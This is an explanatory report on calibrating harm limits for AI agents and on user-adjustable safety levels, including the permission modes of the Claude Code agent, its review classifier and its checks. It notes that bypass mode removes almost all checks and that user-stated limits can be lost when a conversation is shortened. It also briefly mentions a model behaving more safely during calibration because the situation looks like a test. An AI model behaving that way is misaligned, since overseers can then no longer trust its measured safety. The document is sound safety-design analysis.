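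Measuring harmful actions as a share of all steps or only of the steps carried out can change which system has the higher rate. On a set of deliberately harmful tasks, harmful actions made up 4.37% of all steps with CORA and 3.58% with the agent AutoGLM without a safety filter. As a share of the steps carried out, they made up 5.34% with CORA and 6.42% with AutoGLM without a filter.

A limit per step is also much weaker than a limit per run. If each step has an independent 2% chance of harm, a run of 50 steps has a 64% chance of at least one harmful step. An owner who wants to limit harmful deliveries should calibrate the setting on whole deliveries.

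A limit on average risk does not protect every case or every group. A delivery past a school at closing time might carry a 30% risk while most deliveries carry almost none. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) study attacks that change what a language model enters into a tool, such as the account that receives a payment. Fields that name such a target made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on changed fields overall could allow about 8% of target fields to be changed if all the failures fell there. In one test, changed fields made up 2.9% of the total, within a 10% limit, but the filter let through every attacked target field. The remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which requires enough cases in each.

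The promise can also fail if the environment changes. Suppose a street festival makes 5% of deliveries unlike any in the sample, and all of these end in accidents. The overall rate could then rise from 2% to 6.9%. If the owner knows what has changed, they can weight the sample to match. For example, if snow affected 10% of calibration deliveries but affects 30% in winter, each snowy delivery gets a weight of 3 and every other delivery a weight of 7/9. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the promise holds for a weighted version of the rule, provided that snowy deliveries are no more dangerous than before. Weighting can't help with situations that never occurred in the sample, or with a model that behaves more safely during calibration because the deliveries look like a test.

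### When a stricter filter causes more harm

Suppose the robot's filter now checks each step instead of each delivery. The robot's route includes a pedestrian crossing that has a score of 30 but is safe. The filter allows this step at a threshold of 40 but blocks it at 25. At the lower threshold, the robot continues along the kerb and crosses between parked cars, in small moves that each score 20. It has an accident there that it would have avoided at the higher threshold.

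A strict filter can also rule out every action available to an agent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes this problem for filters that require a fixed minimum chance of staying safe, and recommends that the agent then take the safest available action. Without this exception, a robot halfway across a road might stop in traffic because the filter blocks every way off the road.

Calibration on recorded steps can't reveal these problems. Feng and colleagues count a blocked step as harmless, so measured harm can only rise as the threshold loosens. In a test with 1,075 steps, it rose from 0.56% at a threshold of 0.5 to 1.86% at 0.9. For a limit of 5%, the rule chose a threshold of 0.952, where harm was 2.42%. But these figures don't include any harm the agent might do later because of a block. Similarly, *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* proves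 only that a tighter threshold reduces the predicted risk of the next step.

Another result from Feng and colleagues suggests that the danger is real. Adding a filter with handwritten rules to AutoGLM raised harmful steps from 3.58% to 24.37% of all steps. They attribute the increase to rules that don't suit the variety of phone screens. That would explain why the filter missed harmful steps, but not why their share rose. The filter may have led the agent to take worse routes, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

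If losses are not monotone, the rule's guarantee can fail badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which the average loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the limit. This happens because a rule that tries many thresholds is likely to find one that looks safe by luck. Suppose 100 thresholds each have a true accident rate of 3%, a stricter one is perfectly safe, and results at different thresholds are independent. Each of the 100 has about a 2% chance of showing 19 or fewer accidents in 999 deliveries. The rule will therefore choose one of them about 88% of the time, giving an average accident rate of 2.6%. In practice, different thresholds produce much of the same behaviour, so luck usually has a smaller effect.

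### Promises without monotone harm

The simplest fix is to count a delivery as a failure at a given threshold if it ends in an accident at that threshold or any stricter one. This makes the loss monotone, so the original guarantee holds. But the owner has to run every scenario at every threshold, and the resulting setting can be much too cautious.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, keeps the losses as they are and asks how much the choice of threshold depends on any single case. Take n + 1 cases. Let τ₋ᵢ be the threshold that the rule chooses without case i, and τ* the one that a reference rule chooses using all of them. The rule is β-stable if

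$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}L_i(\tau_{-i})\Big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}L_i(\tau^*)\Big]+\beta .$$

The left side is the average loss on unseen cases. The main theorem is that if the reference rule keeps its expected loss at or below b − β, the expected loss on a new case is at most b. An owner who wants to promise an expected loss of at most b therefore sets the target at b − β. For monotone losses, β is zero, which gives the original result.

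The owner can estimate β by resampling the calibration cases, though Angelopoulos doesn't prove that this estimate is reliable. In one experiment, an image classifier could decline to answer but had to be right at least 90% of the time when it did answer. With 1,000 calibration images, β was about 0.006, and accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above with it. In a tumour-marking task, β was 0.00007, so the correction made almost no difference. If β were 0.006 for the delivery robot, the owner would aim for 1.4% and allow 13 accidents instead of 19.

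Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, instead add an error term for the number of thresholds tried. They assume independent cases, a list of m thresholds and a strictest threshold whose true risk is within the limit. Their main theorem states that the threshold τ̂ chosen by the original rule satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\tau)\big]\ \le\ b+D(m,n),\qquad D(m,n)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}} .$$

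The more finely the owner divides the range of thresholds, the larger the error term, but it grows slowly.

| Calibration cases | Error term, 100 thresholds | Error term, 200 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 100,000 | 0.56 points | 0.61 points |

With 1,000 cases and 100 thresholds, the error term is 5.6 points, so an owner who aims for 2% can promise only 7.6%. To promise 2%, they would have to aim for 2% minus the error term, and it takes about 8,000 cases for that target to be above zero. With five thresholds instead of 100, the error term for 1,000 cases is still 4.1 points.

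Aldirawi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this rule cannot avoid an error that grows like √(ln m / n). But the figures in the table are pessimistic for rare harms, because the formula allows for losses that vary as much as a fair coin toss. The paper's supplement gives tighter versions that use the measured variance.

They also tested the corrections on a program that detects objects in photographs, with 2,500 calibration images and a limit of 33%. Over 3,000 random splits of the data, the loss exceeded the limit in about 48% of tests with the original rule, 45% with the stability correction and 1% with the error-term correction. The 48% is consistent with the original rule's guarantee, which applies to the average loss. That average was close to 33%, and when the average is at the limit, about half of the tests will exceed it. The error-term correction lowered the average to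 about 31%, but the program listed 8.7 objects per image instead of 5.1. Making the losses monotone raised that number to 12.6.

The direction of the search also matters, because a loose threshold can pass by luck. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start at the strictest threshold and loosen it only as long as every threshold along the way passes, so the search never reaches a loose threshold if a stricter one has failed. They prove that the expected loss is at most b + Kε, where K limits how fast the loss can change with the threshold and ε measures how far the chosen threshold moves when one case is replaced.

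### Why a higher limit can still bring less harm

Under the original rule, raising the limit never makes the threshold stricter and never lowers measured harm on the calibration sample. Every threshold that passed at the old limit still passes, just as every option open to an ideal agent stays open when its budget is raised. Any newly chosen threshold must therefore have failed at the old limit.

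Raising the limit can still lower true harm if harm isn't monotone in the threshold. Suppose the robot's step filter has a strict threshold with a true accident rate of 2.6%, because of the detours it causes, and a loose one with a rate of 2.2%. In 999 calibration deliveries, the strict threshold by chance produces 19 accidents and the loose one 24. At a limit of 2%, only the strict threshold passes. At 2.5%, the loose one passes too, and the rule chooses it. Raising the limit has loosened the threshold, as it should, but the true accident rate has dropped from 2.6% to 2.2%.

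The size of such a reversal depends on how accurate the calibration is. If no measured rate is wrong by more than half a percentage point, raising the limit can lower the true harm rate by at most one percentage point. A larger sample therefore makes large reversals less likely, as long as the robot works in the environment where the owner calibrated it.

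## Offering users a safety level they can change

An owner who has calibrated a risk setting can let users change it. Several companies already sell products with this kind of control. Users usually know much less than the owner about what each level does, so they rely on the order of the levels and expect a stricter level to be safer.

### Four settings already in use

Tesla's driver-assistance system steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver supervises it. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the Model S manual, lists five speed profiles, from slowest to fastest: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. The profile affects how fast the car goes and how often it changes lanes to go faster. The car starts in Sloth, and the driver can switch profiles while driving with a scroll button on the steering wheel. In every profile, a cabin camera checks that the driver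 is paying attention, and the driver can't turn this off. The page gives no crash rate for any profile.

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max driver-assistance mode. The Independent reported that social media posts had suggested cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Tesla vehicles that month. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), it was reviewing 58 reports of traffic-safety violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't show whether the faster profiles are more dangerous. The available profiles can also vary by country, and when version 14 of the software reached Australia in June 2026, The Driven listed only the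 four slower ones.

Google's *Safety settings* describes filters that software developers can add to Gemini, the company's family of language models. Separate filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to get around the filters. A developer can turn each one off or set it to block content that is likely to be unsafe, using one of three thresholds. In Gemini 2.5 and later models, the filters are off by default. Protections against the most severe harms stay on at every level, and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples. Google's description of the thresholds doesn't include how much harmful content each lets through or how much harmless content it blocks.

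The thresholds also depend only on how likely content is to be unsafe. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although the second injury is worse. A strict threshold can therefore block the milder sentence and let the more violent one through.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has modes that determine when it must ask for approval. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that in Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Another mode lets it edit files in the project folder without asking. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user and blocks those it classifies as too risky, such as releasing software to customers. Bypass mode removes almost all checks.

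Users can switch between most modes with a keystroke, but they can enter bypass mode only if they enabled it when they started the session. An organisation can disable auto and bypass modes for all its staff. Even in bypass mode, the agent needs approval for a few actions, such as deleting the user's home directory, although the user can turn off that prompt too. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't list a rate of harmful actions for each mode.

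The best-documented of the four settings is the glucose target on the Omnipod 5, an insulin pump for people with diabetes. Every five minutes, the pump adjusts insulin delivery to move the wearer's glucose towards the target. Too much insulin causes low glucose, which can lead to seizures or coma, while too little leaves glucose high, which damages the body over time. In *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, Forlenza, Buckingham and colleagues (2021) describe users choosing a target between 110 and 150 mg/dL with their clinician. According to a copy of the user guide on FCC.report, the pump pauses insulin whenever glucose is below 60 mg/dL, whatever the target.

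The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published outcomes at each target in its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The table shows the results for children in a three-month trial. Low means below 70 mg/dL and high means above 180.

| Target (mg/dL) | Children who used it | Time with low glucose (median) | Time with high glucose (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 98 | 1.51% | 29.7% |
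| 120 | 74 | 1.16% | 31.1% |
| 130 | 47 | 0.71% | 34.5% |
| 140 | 12 | 0.59% | 39.9% |
| 150 | 9 | 0.12% | 46.4% |

Time with low glucose fell with each step up in the target, and time with high glucose rose. At the highest target, children spent about 20 minutes less per day with low glucose and about four hours more with high glucose than at the lowest. The target may not have caused all of this difference, because participants chose their own targets and few children used the highest ones.

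The FDA's figures don't include a rate of severe harm at each level. Three of the 240 people in the trial had episodes of low glucose so severe that they needed help, and one had ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. The FDA judged the trial too small to compare the rates of such events and said it would order another study once the device was on sale.

### Should a looser level always bring more risk?

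The simplest argument for a consistent order is that people can learn from the levels they have tried. A driver who finds Standard too fast can choose Chill and expect a calmer drive. If the order fails anywhere, the driver has to learn about each profile separately. But even with a consistent order, the driver can't tell from the order alone how much calmer Chill will be.

A consistent order also reduces the testing needed. Suppose the delivery robot has an accident rate of 1% at level 2 and 1.6% at level 4. If harm never falls as the level rises, the rate at level 3 must lie between 1% and 1.6%. A regulator who wants every level to stay below 2% needs to test only the loosest level.

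The FDA relied on a similar pattern in December 2025, when it allowed a new Omnipod glucose target of 100 without a new clinical study. Its decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *Software as a Medical Device, Therapeutic, Real-World Evidence, Pediatric*, rested partly on simulations of 125 virtual patients. The manufacturer also fitted a statistical model to data from 32,332 people who used targets of 110, 120 or 130, and extended the trend to 100. The two methods predicted low glucose for 1.8% and 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for real users at 110. Both predicted less time with high glucose. The FDA noted that the simulated results matched the trend in earlier clinical studies.

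This argument's weakness is that someone must first establish that the order holds. Tests at levels 2 and 4 can't reveal a reversal at level 3. The argument is strongest where the design guarantees the order. With Google's filters, any content that passes at a strict threshold also passes at a looser one, so loosening a filter can't reduce the amount of harmful material that gets through from a given set of content. A neural network that takes a risk budget as an input has no such guarantee, so its owner still has to test the levels in between.

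The third argument concerns responsibility. Asked about Mad Max, NHTSA said the human driver is "fully responsible" for driving the vehicle. Drivers are easier to hold responsible for choosing a profile if they know that it is riskier than the alternatives. A driver who chooses Sloth and gets a more dangerous car has not knowingly accepted the extra danger. But drivers may know that Hurry is riskier than Standard without knowing by how much, so a provider who wants users to share responsibility should also publish harm rates.

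However, requiring a consistent order for every action can make an agent noticeably less effective. The delivery robot saved 15% less time when it had to keep using, at looser levels, every shortcut it used at a stricter one. The provider can often reduce this loss by choosing the levels carefully or by requiring this nesting only for the most dangerous actions.

Requiring nesting can also remove a safeguard. Claude Code's auto mode is looser than Manual mode because the user no longer approves each risky action. But entering auto mode suspends the user's broadest standing permissions, such as one that allows every shell command. The classifier then reviews those commands and may block some that would have run unchecked in Manual mode. This breaks nesting for a good reason, because auto mode is meant to run without a person watching each step.

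A more basic objection is that guarding against one harm can make another more likely. A higher glucose target makes low blood sugar less likely but high blood sugar more likely. A strict content filter may block a question from someone seeking help after an assault. A coding agent that stops for approval halfway through changing a database may leave the database unusable. In each case, no level is safest in every respect, because loosening the level can reduce some harms while increasing others.

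Providers can say which harm the level controls and publish its effect on the others, as the FDA did for glucose. A label such as "glucose target" is also better than "safety level", which suggests that one end of the scale is simply safe and may mislead people whose main danger is at that end.

On balance, a provider should ensure that choosing a stricter level never increases the total amount of the harm named in the control. It shouldn't require the same of each individual action. Nested permissions are worth their drawbacks where someone, such as an inspector who has approved certain routes, relies on a particular permission, or where an action can't be undone.

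### Choosing the levels

Tesla used to let drivers set exactly how far the car could exceed the speed limit. According to the release notes in TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025), the scroll button now selects a named profile instead. Tesla can test each of the five profiles separately, whereas a scale with a hundred positions would need far more testing or a lot of interpolation. If it takes about 3,800 runs per level to tell a 2% harm rate from a 3% rate, five levels need 19,000 runs and a hundred need 380,000.

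Names can be vague. The Model S manual describes Sloth as driving under the speed limit, while the Model Y edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes it as driving "at or below" the limit. The Omnipod has a better design, with a few levels that each have a number in a unit its users already measure. A provider whose agent has no natural unit could calibrate each level and show the result next to the level's name, such as "about one accident in 200 deliveries".

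Each level also needs its own data, and ordinary use may not supply enough. *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* reports that 61% of users chose the lowest target and only 9% chose one above 130. The children in the FDA's trial provided 6,289 days of data at a target of 110 but only 73 at 150. The levels that protect most against low blood sugar were thus the least tested. A provider can correct this by assigning levels at random. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* describes a trial of another insulin pump, the MiniMed 780G, in which 157 people used targets of 100 and 120 in random order. Each person tried both, so differences between the people who prefer each target couldn't explain the result.

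If tests show no difference between two levels, the provider should consider merging them. Two of the five risk personas that Okada and colleagues gave to foraging agents produced identical behaviour, so a user who switched between them would gain nothing. But a test with too few runs may miss a real difference. Suppose the robot's accident rate is 1.5% at one level and 1.4% at the next, looser level, with 2,000 runs at each. The true rate at the looser level could be from 0.8 points lower to 0.6 points higher than at the stricter one. If users wouldn't care about a difference of less than one point, the provider can merge the levels. If half a point matters to them, the provider needs more runs.

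The provider should compare other outcomes before merging two levels. Adults in the FDA's trial had low glucose almost equally often at targets of 110 and 120 (about 1% and 0.9% of the time). But they had high glucose less often at 110 (23.1% of the time, compared with 25.4% at 120), so some users may still want both levels.

Some neighbouring levels differ more than users expect. A reviewer for Teslarati found a "sizeable gap" between neighbouring profiles in one version of Tesla's software. That is one person's impression, but Okada and colleagues measured a similar jump in their agents, whose capture rate more than doubled between the middle level and the next. When a step has such a large effect, the provider can warn the user and state the measured change, or add a level in between. Warning users at every step would be less useful because they would soon stop reading the warnings.

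Claude Code shows a warning the first time someone enables bypass mode, and requires them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without checks. It doesn't ask for confirmation when someone switches to auto mode with the usual keystroke. The order of the modes is also a weakness, because if a user has enabled both, the keystroke passes through bypass mode on the way to auto mode. Someone who stops one press too early ends up with almost no checks. Arranging the modes from strictest to loosest would prevent this.

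### Limits that users can't change

Some protections should stay in place at every level, especially when the user isn't the only person at risk. Someone who chooses a glucose target bears the consequences, but a driver who chooses the Mad Max setting also affects pedestrians and other drivers. Those people had no say in the choice, so the provider or a regulator has to set a minimum level of safety for them.

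A floor works better as a rule in the program than as an instruction to a language model. Claude Code's classifier considers limits the user states in conversation, such as an instruction not to publish any changes. But Anthropic warns that the agent can lose such a limit when it shortens a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which doesn't depend on what remains in the conversation.

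The provider also has to decide who can loosen the setting. A file in a Claude Code project can't turn on auto or bypass mode, so someone who downloads a stranger's project doesn't take on the risk level the stranger chose. Under the same principle, users could choose among approved written safety configurations but not write their own.

When harms can vary independently, separate limits let users accept one without accepting another. Google suggests that a video game developer might allow more dangerous content because of the nature of the game. Separate filters let the developer do this without also allowing more hate speech. Separate limits are harder to offer on an insulin pump because reducing the risk of high blood sugar increases the risk of low blood sugar. Pausing insulin when blood sugar is below 60 mg/dL partly solves this problem by limiting lows even when the user has chosen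 an aggressive target.

Nested permissions are easiest to guarantee if the provider defines each level as the previous one plus some additions. Claude Code's modes don't follow this pattern. Plan mode is for research and normally doesn't allow edits, but it can let the classifier approve some shell commands that Manual mode would ask the user about. Plan mode may therefore not be the safer choice for a user who wants to approve every such command.

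### Changing the level during a task

A new level usually takes effect while the agent is doing something. If the user chooses a stricter level, the agent should apply it to new actions at once, but it can't always stop what it has started. A robot halfway across a road should finish crossing even if the new level forbids that road. The Teslarati reviewer noticed abrupt braking when switching from Mad Max to Hurry. They weren't concerned, but a sudden slowdown in heavy traffic could cause a crash. The provider should therefore test the transitions as well as the levels.

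Some effects of the old level can't be reversed. Raising the glucose target on an insulin pump doesn't remove insulin already delivered, so the user may still have low glucose for some time. A robot may already have caused 6 units of harm under a budget of 10 when the user cuts the budget to 5. It can't meet the new limit, so it should tell the user and take the least harmful way to finish or stop.

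An approval given under the old level may also be out of date. When a Claude Code user switches modes while the classifier is reviewing an action, the program discards the verdict if the new mode wouldn't have involved that review. It then asks the user or, in a mode that never asks, refuses the action. If an administrator disables auto mode, running sessions leave it when they receive the instruction. In earlier versions, they stayed in auto mode until they ended, so a long task could have continued for hours under a setting the organisation had withdrawn.

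A temporary level should end by itself. The Omnipod has an activity setting for exercise, which raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL and reduces insulin for at most 24 hours. If users had to remember to turn it off, they might spend days with high glucose. A time limit is just as useful for a coding agent given extra freedom for one task.

### When users feel protected

People may take more risks when they feel safer, which economists call risk compensation. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules for American cars had not reduced road deaths, because drivers responded by driving more dangerously. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than drivers without them and had about as many accidents. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws had saved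 lives, and they found no significant evidence that drivers had become more careless.

The effect therefore seems to depend on the kind of protection. Drivers can notice better brakes whenever they slow down, while a seat belt makes a difference only in a crash. A safety level that users choose and see on a screen may be more like the brakes, although none of these studies involved an adjustable agent.

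Even moderate compensation could cancel the benefit of a stricter level. Suppose the delivery robot makes a dangerous mistake on 2% of deliveries at a loose level and on 1% at a strict one, and a person watching remotely can step in. At the loose level, the person pays close attention and catches 80% of the mistakes, so 0.4% of deliveries end in an accident. At the strict level, the person relaxes and catches only half, so the accident rate rises to 0.5% even though the robot makes half as many mistakes.

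A test of the robot alone would miss this. The provider should also measure harm with real users at each level and apply the same checks to users at every level. Tesla's camera monitors drivers in both Sloth and Mad Max, and drivers lose access to the system for a week after five serious lapses of attention. Anthropic advises users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations, which is weaker than a check because users can ignore the advice.

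### When the stricter level is more dangerous

A user who chooses a stricter level usually accepts slower or less helpful service in return for less harm. If the stricter level actually causes more harm, the user gets both worse service and more harm. Suppose a delivery robot has an accident rate of 1.2% at level 3 and 1.6% at level 2, which is meant to be stricter. A customer who switched from level 3 to level 2 would have four more accidents per thousand deliveries, and might also have trusted the robot on more difficult routes, believing it was now safer.

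The provider first has to establish that the reversal is real. In the study by Forlenza and colleagues, the median time with low glucose was 0.9% for the 18 adults who used a target of 130 and 0.5% for the 12 who used 110, although a higher target should reduce low glucose. Time in the healthy range was also highest at 130. The researchers warn that comparisons between targets were unreliable because the study was small, each period was short and the order of targets wasn't random. In the later, larger trial, adults had low glucose 0.26% of the time at 130 and 0.99% at 110, as expected. Only nine adults used 130, so this result isn't conclusive, but withdrawing that level after the first study would probably have been a mistake.

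How long the provider can wait depends on the possible harm. The provider can repeat the test before changing anything if the worst outcome is a damaged parcel, but it should suspend the suspect level while it investigates if people could be seriously injured.

Once new runs confirm the reversal, the quickest fix may be to use the looser level's policy at the stricter level too. For the robot, this would cut the accident rate at level 2 from 1.6% to 1.2%. But the provider should first check each kind of harm separately. If the looser policy damages fewer parcels but injures more pedestrians, the provider should instead move users to a stricter level that has passed its tests, or ask them which harm they would rather avoid.

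The provider should also tell everyone who used the faulty level, since they may have relied on it in their own decisions. This requires a record of which level and software version each person was using. The FDA requires insulin pump software of this kind to log user inputs, settings and other critical events. An investigator can then link an injury to the level in use at the time, and the provider can't blame a user for choosing a risky level when the records show the user chose a strict one.
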